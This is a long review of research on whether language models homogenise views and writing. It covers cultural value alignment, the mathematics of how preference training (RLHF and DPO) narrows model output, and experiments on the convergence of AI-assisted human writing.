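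ChatGPT did not always apply the scheme consistently in borderline cases. In a single conversation, it described national flags as both physical and abstract, and later as physical and not abstract. Köhler and Neuhaus also kept only the categories that appeared consistently, which made them more likely to find a stable core. Still, most English speakers would recognise that core as common sense, which is roughly what one would expect from a system trained on their writing.

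### National values and the language of the question

Surveys of values let researchers compare models with far more people, but the questions set the categories in advance. A survey can show that a model rates the importance of God lower than Egyptians do, but not whether the model would have brought up God without being asked.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that they clustered around the views of one part of the population. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to many countries. According to *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), later studies have repeatedly found that models' answers resemble those of people in the United States or other Western countries, even when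 the question is in another language. It also warns that a model's multiple-choice answers can differ from what it writes freely, and can change with small changes in wording.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported that GPT's answers differed by language. They were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese, with more weight on relationships and context, and more independent and analytic in English. Sun and Wang (2025) dispute this finding in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*.

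In the most useful recent test, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. They measured the distance between a model's answer and the local population's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then checked how much closer the model came than when it was asked in English with nothing added. Sometimes they changed only the language. In other versions they named the user's country, asked the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

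| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

A positive figure means that the model moved closer to local opinion. Changing the language changed the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average, but three of the four models moved slightly away from local opinion on net. Asking for a prediction helped most, except with Claude, where it did no better than a persona. Even so, GPT-5.4's average distance from local opinion fell only from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because the model gave a single answer while people in a population give a range of answers.

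The models did best where a country differs from the English-speaking world in an obvious way, such as religion in Jordan, and worst on matters such as trust in institutions. They seem to capture other people's values only roughly. A closer match to a country's answers also does not guarantee that a model reflects the variety within that country. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that improvements in matching reduced diversity.

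Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The main result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values on a five-point scale. This comparison seems unreliable because Wedgwood and colleagues list the survey questions it uses for women's careers and divorce, numbers 75 and 45, under trust in institutions and traditional authority.

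The comparison between languages does not depend on those questions. When prompts in both languages stated the user's country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini's slightly more so, by about 0.14 each. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. The scores came from two AI judges that agreed only moderately, so differences this small need to be replicated. But they fit the survey results in that writing in one's own language can change the answer without making it more local.

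### Categories by default and on request

A defender of chatbots can reply that most of this concerns a model's default answers. Köhler and Neuhaus point out that a suitable prompt will produce a Platonic or an Aristotelian account of change. Bard could describe humans as interconnected, and GPT-5.4's answers could move towards Jordanian opinion when it was asked to predict that opinion. A system that can describe many schemes does not lack them, and it may well have a wider range than any of its users. A curious resident could learn from it what a street means to a shopkeeper, a child or an anthropologist.

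This is a good objection to the claim that models can represent the world in only one way, but it is weaker against the worry about homogenisation, which concerns what people actually receive. People can ask for a missing category only if they notice that it is missing. A resident who has never thought of the street as a place of memory has no reason to ask about memory, yet would have gained the most from the suggestion.

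Asking for something different can also lead to another default. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 fruits, compared with 4 when asked for any fruit. Durian made up 44% of the answers, and the three most common fruits made up 84%. A user who asks for an unfamiliar world view may likewise get a stereotype of it, as the catch-all term "Indigenous ontologies" suggests.

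The weak point in this reply is that researchers have mostly tested defaults with bare questions, while real requests often include context. For example, someone might write that the council wants to remove the benches where her father used to sit. A good answer would discuss memory, even though she didn't use the word. If chatbots regularly respond to such cues, their answers will use many different categories without people having to name them, and laboratory tests will have exaggerated the effect of defaults.

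Studying actual conversations could settle much of this. Researchers would collect a large sample of open questions, along with everything the user had written, and record which categories the user brought and which the answer added or dropped. They would also need to know which categories similar people use when discussing the same matter without a chatbot. The objection would hold in practice as well as in principle if the answers varied as much as those people do. But if the answers kept returning to safety, accessibility and comfort even when users had hinted at something else, the worry about defaults would be justified.

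Work on this scale is feasible. Jeripity Venkata cites an analysis in which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, examined 308,000 real conversations. Claude expressed values in about 35% of them, with an emphasis on personal autonomy. But the analysis covered values present in the answers, and detecting a missing category requires a record of what people would otherwise have talked about.

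## How does training on preferences narrow what a model says?

A chatbot may be able to describe a street as a place of memory but still write about its safety nearly every time. Preference training can produce this lopsided default even when the preference data is perfect and the people who compared the answers were almost evenly divided.

### From choices to scores

Suppose raters compare two answers to the question of what makes a good street. Answer A is about safety, answer B is about memory, and 60% of raters prefer A. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the answers have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

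$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405, gives 60%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

A difference of 0.405 still means that raters choose memory 40% of the time, so the minority has not yet disappeared. But the scores don't show whether the same 40% of people always choose it or everyone chooses it some of the time.

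### How a modest majority becomes near-unanimity

Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. If nothing but the score counted, the best policy would be to give answer A every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this would be so even if raters had split 51 to 49. To keep the chatbot from chasing high scores too far, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then aims to maximise

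$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

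At the best possible $\pi$, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The quantity $r(y) - \beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must therefore be the same for every answer, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut that trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

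If a share $p$ of raters prefers A, the odds of the trained model giving A rather than B are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the answer about safety, the trained model's odds of giving it are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 1, the odds stay at 1.5 and the model writes about safety 60% of the time. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and it writes about safety 98% of the time. The table gives the share of A answers for other majorities.

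| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The effect of these values depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If the scores stay on the Bradley-Terry scale, the usual settings raise the raters' odds to the 10th power or higher.

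Sharpening of this kind is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If 80% of raters recognise the correct date of a battle and 20% make a mistake, a model that always gives the correct date is better than one that repeats the mistakes. The exponent works like a majority vote, which is appropriate for errors but not for a disagreement about streets, and the formula treats both the same way.

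The formula also describes the endpoint of training, which real training may not reach. It assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. Some real models do come close to the predicted extreme. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues that models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Slocum and colleagues found a milder narrowing when they asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The model repeatedly used the same name and the same family relationship.

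Researchers disagree about which part of the objective reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimum of the usual objective is itself collapsed, so better optimisation would not restore variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the penalty as a guarantee against collapse, because the optimum leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could give.

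Much of the disagreement among the four positions is about emphasis, since the same optimum supports them all. The reward sharpens the distribution, and at the usual settings the penalty does too little to limit this. Guaranteeing the minority view some probability also does little to preserve it when an 80/20 split in preferences leaves it with about one answer in a million.

### When the starting model outweighs the raters

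A stronger penalty gives more weight to the starting model, so it doesn't simply solve the problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer about memory, but the starting model gives it only 10% of the time. The trained model gives it 14% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 86% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1. In general, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model favors neither answer.

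In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, training practically disregards a minority's preference. They trace it to starting models that already favour one answer by 99 to 1 or more. To see how common such imbalances are, they had a starting model write two answers to each of many prompts and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

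This test probably exaggerates the problem for views. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a longer answer is usually far less probable than a shorter one. The researchers suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. A particular paragraph about memory may also be extremely improbable even if paragraphs about memory are common.

Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a matching regulariser, the term $-\ln\pi(y)$, which rewards the model for spreading its probability. The objective becomes

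$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\big].$$

By the same reasoning as before, $r(y) - \ln\pi(y)$ must now be equal for all answers, so $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters split 60/40 between two answers, the trained model gives those answers in a 60/40 ratio, whatever their probabilities under the starting model.

In practice, the first version produced gibberish. On OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and only the pull toward the starting model had kept the model from producing them.

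Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the matching term only to answers that the starting model found reasonably probable, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This reduced the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the Llama answers did not become more varied. In the run that produced the 29% figure, their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 and their length more than doubled. Matching the reward model also helps a minority only to the extent that the reward model represents that minority's preference correctly.

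### A taste for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that built Community Alignment, argues that raters' choices are a slanted record of what they value. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and tend to trust text that is easy to process. If raters do the same, they will favour conventional answers over equally good unusual ones, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias.

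They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a pretrained model. The score then has two parts:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}(y)$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, putting this score into the optimum gives

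$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the first affects their relative probabilities. Its exponent is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. In the earlier examples a majority had to prefer one answer, but this narrowing occurs even when the answers don't differ in quality.

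To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model was used to calculate the probabilities. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

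The bias looks real, but its cause is less certain. Of two equally correct answers, the more conventional one may also be clearer or better organised. In one of the four further datasets, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences, so they are not evidence about human psychology.

The measured $\alpha$ also cannot be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, so with $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. A starting model that names oak 60% of the time and maple 40% would then end up naming oak 94% of the time. For an answer of 100 tokens, the same bias gives an exponent of only about 1.06. The evidence that raters favour typical text is therefore stronger than the evidence that this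 preference accounts for most of the narrowing in long answers.

A larger dataset does not remove the bias, which is a problem for the hope that better preference data will preserve pluralism. More choices by people with the same taste only give a more precise estimate of that taste. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the bias.

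### Causes other than preferences

Preference training could explain why one company's model keeps giving the same answer, but not by itself why different companies' models give the same answer as each other. That may happen because the models are first trained on similar text. If "time is a river" is already the most likely answer from two models, and preference training makes each model's most likely answer even more likely, both will end up giving that answer.

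Narrowing also begins before raters are involved. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) attributes this, as Sourati and colleagues do, both to gaps in the training text and to models exaggerating whatever dominates it. Parikh found that word frequency alone does not explain which answers dominate. In only 14 of 96 categories was the models' top answer also the most common English word among their answers. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but made up only 4 of 828 answers when models had to name a vegetable. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer's share would have averaged 12% instead of 63%.

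Developers also train models on other models' outputs. The open model family Olmo 3, for instance, learnt to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and some of its other training examples came from OpenAI's GPT models. A habit in one of these models can pass to a new model before any rater has seen the new model's answers. Models trained repeatedly on generated text lose rare patterns first.

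Reinforcement learning can reduce variety without using human preferences. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined training on problems whose answers a program can check. The models' answers became less varied even on problems where they had not yet found a correct answer to converge on.

### Where in training the variety goes

Some developers publish the intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can measure how much diversity each training stage removes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3 built from the same pretrained model. Think is trained to write out its reasoning, Instruct is trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero goes straight to reinforcement learning without example answers or preference pairs. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries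 to value questions. Zhang and colleagues had run a similar study on poems by Tülu 3 70B. Both teams measured diversity by the distance between embeddings, and the table shows how much of the pretrained model's diversity remained after each stage.

| Model | After example answers | After preference training | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% | – |
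| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

In all three models that went through the full training sequence, training on example answers caused the largest loss of diversity. Preference training then halved the diversity that remained in Tülu's poems and removed more than a third of what remained in Instruct. This fits Murthy and colleagues' finding that preference-trained models show lower conceptual diversity. Preference training removed little from Think, perhaps because little remained.

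Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early drop to its having only two teachers, since Instruct's examples came from more sources. This is plausible, but nobody has yet varied only the number of teachers. The two sets of examples also differed in content, and Instruct started from the Think model after Think's first stage, so its 62% is partly a recovery. RL-Zero is not an easy alternative, because it solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

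Other studies disagree about which training stage narrows output most. Parikh found a large shift during training on example answers. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the average surprise of a one-word answer, given the answers of all other models, fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44. Each bit halves a probability, so its answers typically became about 11 times as likely to match the others'. Later stages changed little. This makes it hard to explain the one-word results mainly by typicality bias in preference data, although the formula predicts its largest effect for such answers. By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues report that *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared stories by models from the same family, found the steepest drop in diversity at preference training.

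Training on example answers need not narrow a model either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were more varied than the data they should have matched, and that further training moved models towards the right level of variety whether they started above or below it. The effect seems to depend on how varied the examples are. This matters for preference training too, because the model that has learnt from the examples becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the next stage. If it has almost stopped writing about memory, raters will seldom see an answer about memory to prefer.

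### How much of the lost variety mattered?

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that much of the variety that training appears to remove either had little value or is still there. They compared the pretrained Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics and 50 other open questions, with five answers per question. On the controversial topics, the average word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the chat model's answers were about 11 times as long as the pretrained model's, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

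Lake and colleagues then looked for information in the pretrained model's answers that the chat model left out. Answers with a lot of such information were mostly unhelpful, and some were irrelevant. The helpful ones largely overlapped with a single answer from the chat model. The pretrained model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides and did so consistently. Some of the variety that had appeared between answers therefore now appeared within individual answers.

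The pretrained model could also imitate the chat model closely when its prompt included worked examples and hints about content. This suggests that training mostly selected from responses the pretrained model could already produce and added little new.

GPT-4 judged the helpfulness, the coverage and the stances. It was itself trained on preferences, so it may well favor conventional answers too and mark unfamiliar but worthwhile ideas as unhelpful. The models also date from 2023. Still, the shift from one-sided to two-sided answers is large.

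Karouzos and colleagues later measured how much of the lost diversity came from removing errors. For six tasks with checkable answers, they compared the drop in diversity among all answers with the drop among correct ones. If training had only removed mistakes, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before. On one programming test, less than 10% of the drop remained among correct answers, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. In mathematics 57% to 64% remained, and in a test of following instructions 83% did. The defence that training removes errors therefore holds much better for some tasks than for others.

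Questions of value have no answer key, so nobody can divide the loss of diversity this way. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and divisive issues, Think's answers were 78% less diverse than the pretrained model's. In its stories, variety of meaning fell by 63%, even though variety of wording more than tripled. Think's answers to the PRISM prompts still contradicted one another, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected several points of view or just inconsistency.

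An answer that presents both sides includes only the disagreement already named in the question. A chatbot asked whether a street should close to cars can weigh safety against trade fairly and still leave out people's memories of the street.

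## Do people who use AI write and create more alike?

Someone who uses a chatbot when writing to the council about a good street can reject its answer, mix it with her own memories, or have it correct only her spelling. Her letter may differ from her neighbour's even if the chatbot told them both the same thing. Researchers compare what people produce with and without AI to find out how much the similarity between models' answers carries over into users' work.

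### Borrowed ideas and suggested words

An early experiment found that AI helped individual writers but made their stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to get no AI help, the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

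Stories by writers who had access to five AI ideas were rated 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful (roughly, more publishable) than stories by writers who worked alone. Most of the gain went to writers who had done poorly on the Divergent Association Task, a test in which people list ten unrelated words, and the best performers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range, though this comparison is rough because a range depends on the two most extreme stories. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 4 points closer to the AI's ideas than stories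 by writers without it, which suggests that the added similarity came from those ideas. About 12% of the writers who could ask for an idea never did, so the effect of using one was probably somewhat larger.

Unlike a chatbot, autocomplete offers words before anyone asks. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied it with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key.

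The AI suggestions increased the similarity of essays within each country, and increased it more between the two countries. The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Agarwal and colleagues also compared each country's AI-assisted essays with the other's unassisted ones to see which group was moving towards the other. The Indian writers moved towards the Americans (effect size 0.22) more than the Americans moved towards them (0.12).

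A simple classifier also became less accurate at identifying a writer's country, falling from 90.6% to 83.5% overall and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails. People rarely mention food or festivals when they ask for leave, so the suggestions must have affected more than which topics people chose. Improved grammar doesn't explain the convergence either, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

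The first food that the system suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Few Indian writers adopted these suggestions. Sushi appeared in three of their essays with AI and in none without it, and the share who wrote about Christmas hardly changed. The suggestions seem to have had more influence on how people described their own customs. One participant without AI wrote about Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi, while one with AI focused on sweets, gifts and family gatherings. If that pattern were general, it would mean that people using AI tend to describe a religious festival as a social occasion, but Agarwal and colleagues chose these essays as illustrations, so they do not show how common the pattern is.

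Their similarity tests also understate the margin of error. The main test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays and a single unusual writer affects dozens of pairs.

### The average effect

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* Several effect sizes often came from the same study, so they used a three-level model to account for their dependence. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that AI users' work was more alike, with an average effect size of 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is more similar to others than about 63% of unassisted pieces are.

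Wenger and Kenett found effect sizes of 1.4 to 2.2 when they compared models' answers with people's. The measures vary too much for an exact comparison, but users' work appears to converge much less than the models' answers do. People evidently change, select or ignore much of what the models give them.

The effect also depends on the task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This may be because a defined problem has some obvious solutions, which a chatbot will offer to everyone.

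De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, had produced the effect. But most of the studies concerned text, and too few concerned music to support any conclusion about it. Few followed real-world work or tested whether the effect persists after people stop using AI. The two researchers told Dolan that AI use can lead people to "think alike", but the studies measured ideas, designs and texts. The conference paper's title fits this evidence better because it mentions only creative output.

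### Writing outside the laboratory

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, who set out the homogenisation thesis, also worked on a much larger study of writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed over 880,000 texts. Its best-known result, from an experiment on 2,000 of those texts, is that rewriting by AI reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

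The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. The instructions were ordinary ones, such as "Rephrase the following text". The researchers then scored each text's complexity from five features, including how varied its vocabulary was and how far apart grammatically linked words were. A fall in the variance of these scores means the texts became more alike in complexity, whether or not they became simpler.

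In the main results, which cover two instructions, variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source. One of those decreases works out to about 18%, slightly below the reported range. When Llama corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

The rewritten texts kept most of the original content. The two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and four of the researchers gave 20 pairs an average of 2.97 out of 3 for similarity of meaning. But rewriting can change a text's voice even when the events stay the same. In one story, a captive strapped to a chair could still twist from side to side. After a request for academic style, this became "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

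Rewriting also made it harder to tell who the author was. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to identify, for instance, a US Congress member's party from their speeches. The party classifiers scored 0.664 on the original speeches and 0.591 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.490 for guessing. Most of the new mistakes were Republicans' speeches classified as Democrats'.

### Can a before-and-after comparison show the cause?

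The rewriting experiment shows what AI can do to a text, but not how much it has changed what people publish. To study that, Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance in complexity from 2018 and looked for a change when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

| Source | Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | 80,238 | Already falling | No clear change | Fell almost three times as fast |
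| Reddit stories | 318,490 | No clear trend | No clear change | Fell |
| Patch, a local news site | 379,583 | Rising slightly | Fell sharply | Fell slightly |

This kind of comparison assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without ChatGPT. Nobody can check this, because there was no similar group of writers without access to it. If a site changed its rules or attracted different contributors around the same time, the effect would look the same. The abstracts were becoming more alike years before ChatGPT, so something else was already causing that. The sudden drop at Patch is also suspicious, because few local reporters could have adopted a new tool within weeks.

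Sourati and colleagues therefore used a detector to estimate the share of AI-written texts each month. They tested whether past values of this share improved predictions of the variance over those based on its own past values alone. This is called a Granger causality test, but despite its name it establishes prediction rather than causation. The share improved predictions for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch.

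The Reddit result is weaker than it looks. The test used the previous 20 months of both series, which is a lot to estimate from 83 monthly figures. The researchers attribute the long delay to Reddit users adopting AI more slowly, but the detector measured AI use in the stories themselves. If AI-written stories are more uniform, the variance should fall as soon as they appear.

If AI rewrites a fifth of all texts and reduces the variance among them by 30%, overall variance falls by about 6%. The fall is smaller if the rewritten texts also become more complex on average than the rest, because that adds a difference between the two groups. While only some people use AI, the mix of assisted and unassisted writing could even be more varied than either kind alone.

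The experiment and the trends together make it likely that AI has contributed to the decline, particularly in the abstracts and the Reddit stories. They do not show how much of the decline AI caused. A better test would follow the same writers over time and measure how much each used AI.

### Is it only style?

Burtch comes closer to such a test. He compared 61,565 entries submitted to 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026 and found that they had become more alike in surface form but not in approach.

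His simplest example of convergence is the random seed, a number that programmers set so that a program's random steps come out the same each time. The choice hardly matters, since any number will do, but many programmers choose 42, the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT, the share of seeded entries that used 42 was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards it rose by about 1.2 points a month, and it reached 91.9% in May 2026.

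After ChatGPT's release, contest entries became more alike in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing graphs, but contestants' choices of machine-learning algorithm did not converge. To rule out an influx of beginners as the cause, Burtch compared people who had entered contests before ChatGPT with their own earlier work. Their code also moved closer to their rivals' in its symbols but not in its approach.

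A less reassuring result comes from Burtch's estimate of AI use in each contest, which he made by training a program to recognise AI-written comments in the code. An increase of 10 percentage points in AI use went with a fall of 0.017 in the distance between entries' symbols and a fall of 0.009 in the distance between their approaches. The second fall was statistically significant, but approaches spanned about as many independent directions as before, so any narrowing was slight.

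In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes what people say as well as how they say it. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Of those, 27 used it to write much of the text. The others used it lightly, for information or criticism, or not at all.

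The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and clustered tightly in a plot of embeddings. Light users' essays resembled those of people without AI. Heavy users considered their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were as satisfied with them as everyone else.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but they chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to leave the essay to a chatbot, and would perhaps have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The result shows that heavy use was associated with neutrality, but not how much of the neutrality came from the chatbot.

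A second part of the study avoids the problem by starting from finished drafts. In 2021, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students made small changes in different directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, that moved the essays into a region of the plot where no student's essay lay. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

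Embeddings also respond to style, so part of this common shift may be a change in tone rather than opinion. But some changes affected the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion. The paper gives such cases as examples, which don't show how often an edit reverses an argument.

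Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that prohibits reviewers from using AI to write them. A detector had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one human review and one AI-generated review, so differences between papers cannot explain the results. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity. The AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for human reviews, although the study's abstract gives the gap as a full point.

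The reviews are the best evidence here of a change in categories, because they concern what counts as a merit or a fault in research. If more reviewers have AI write their reviews, authors will get more questions about scalability and fewer about clarity. This can happen even if the reviewers' own standards stay the same.

### What people leave to the AI

Burtch suggests that people's work converges in the choices they leave to the AI and stays varied in the ones they make themselves, which fits most of these results. A Kaggle contestant may tell the AI which algorithm to use but not what to call the variables. A heavy user in the essay experiment may leave the whole argument to it, including the conclusion. Doshi and Hauser's writers composed their own stories, but many took the starting idea from GPT-4.

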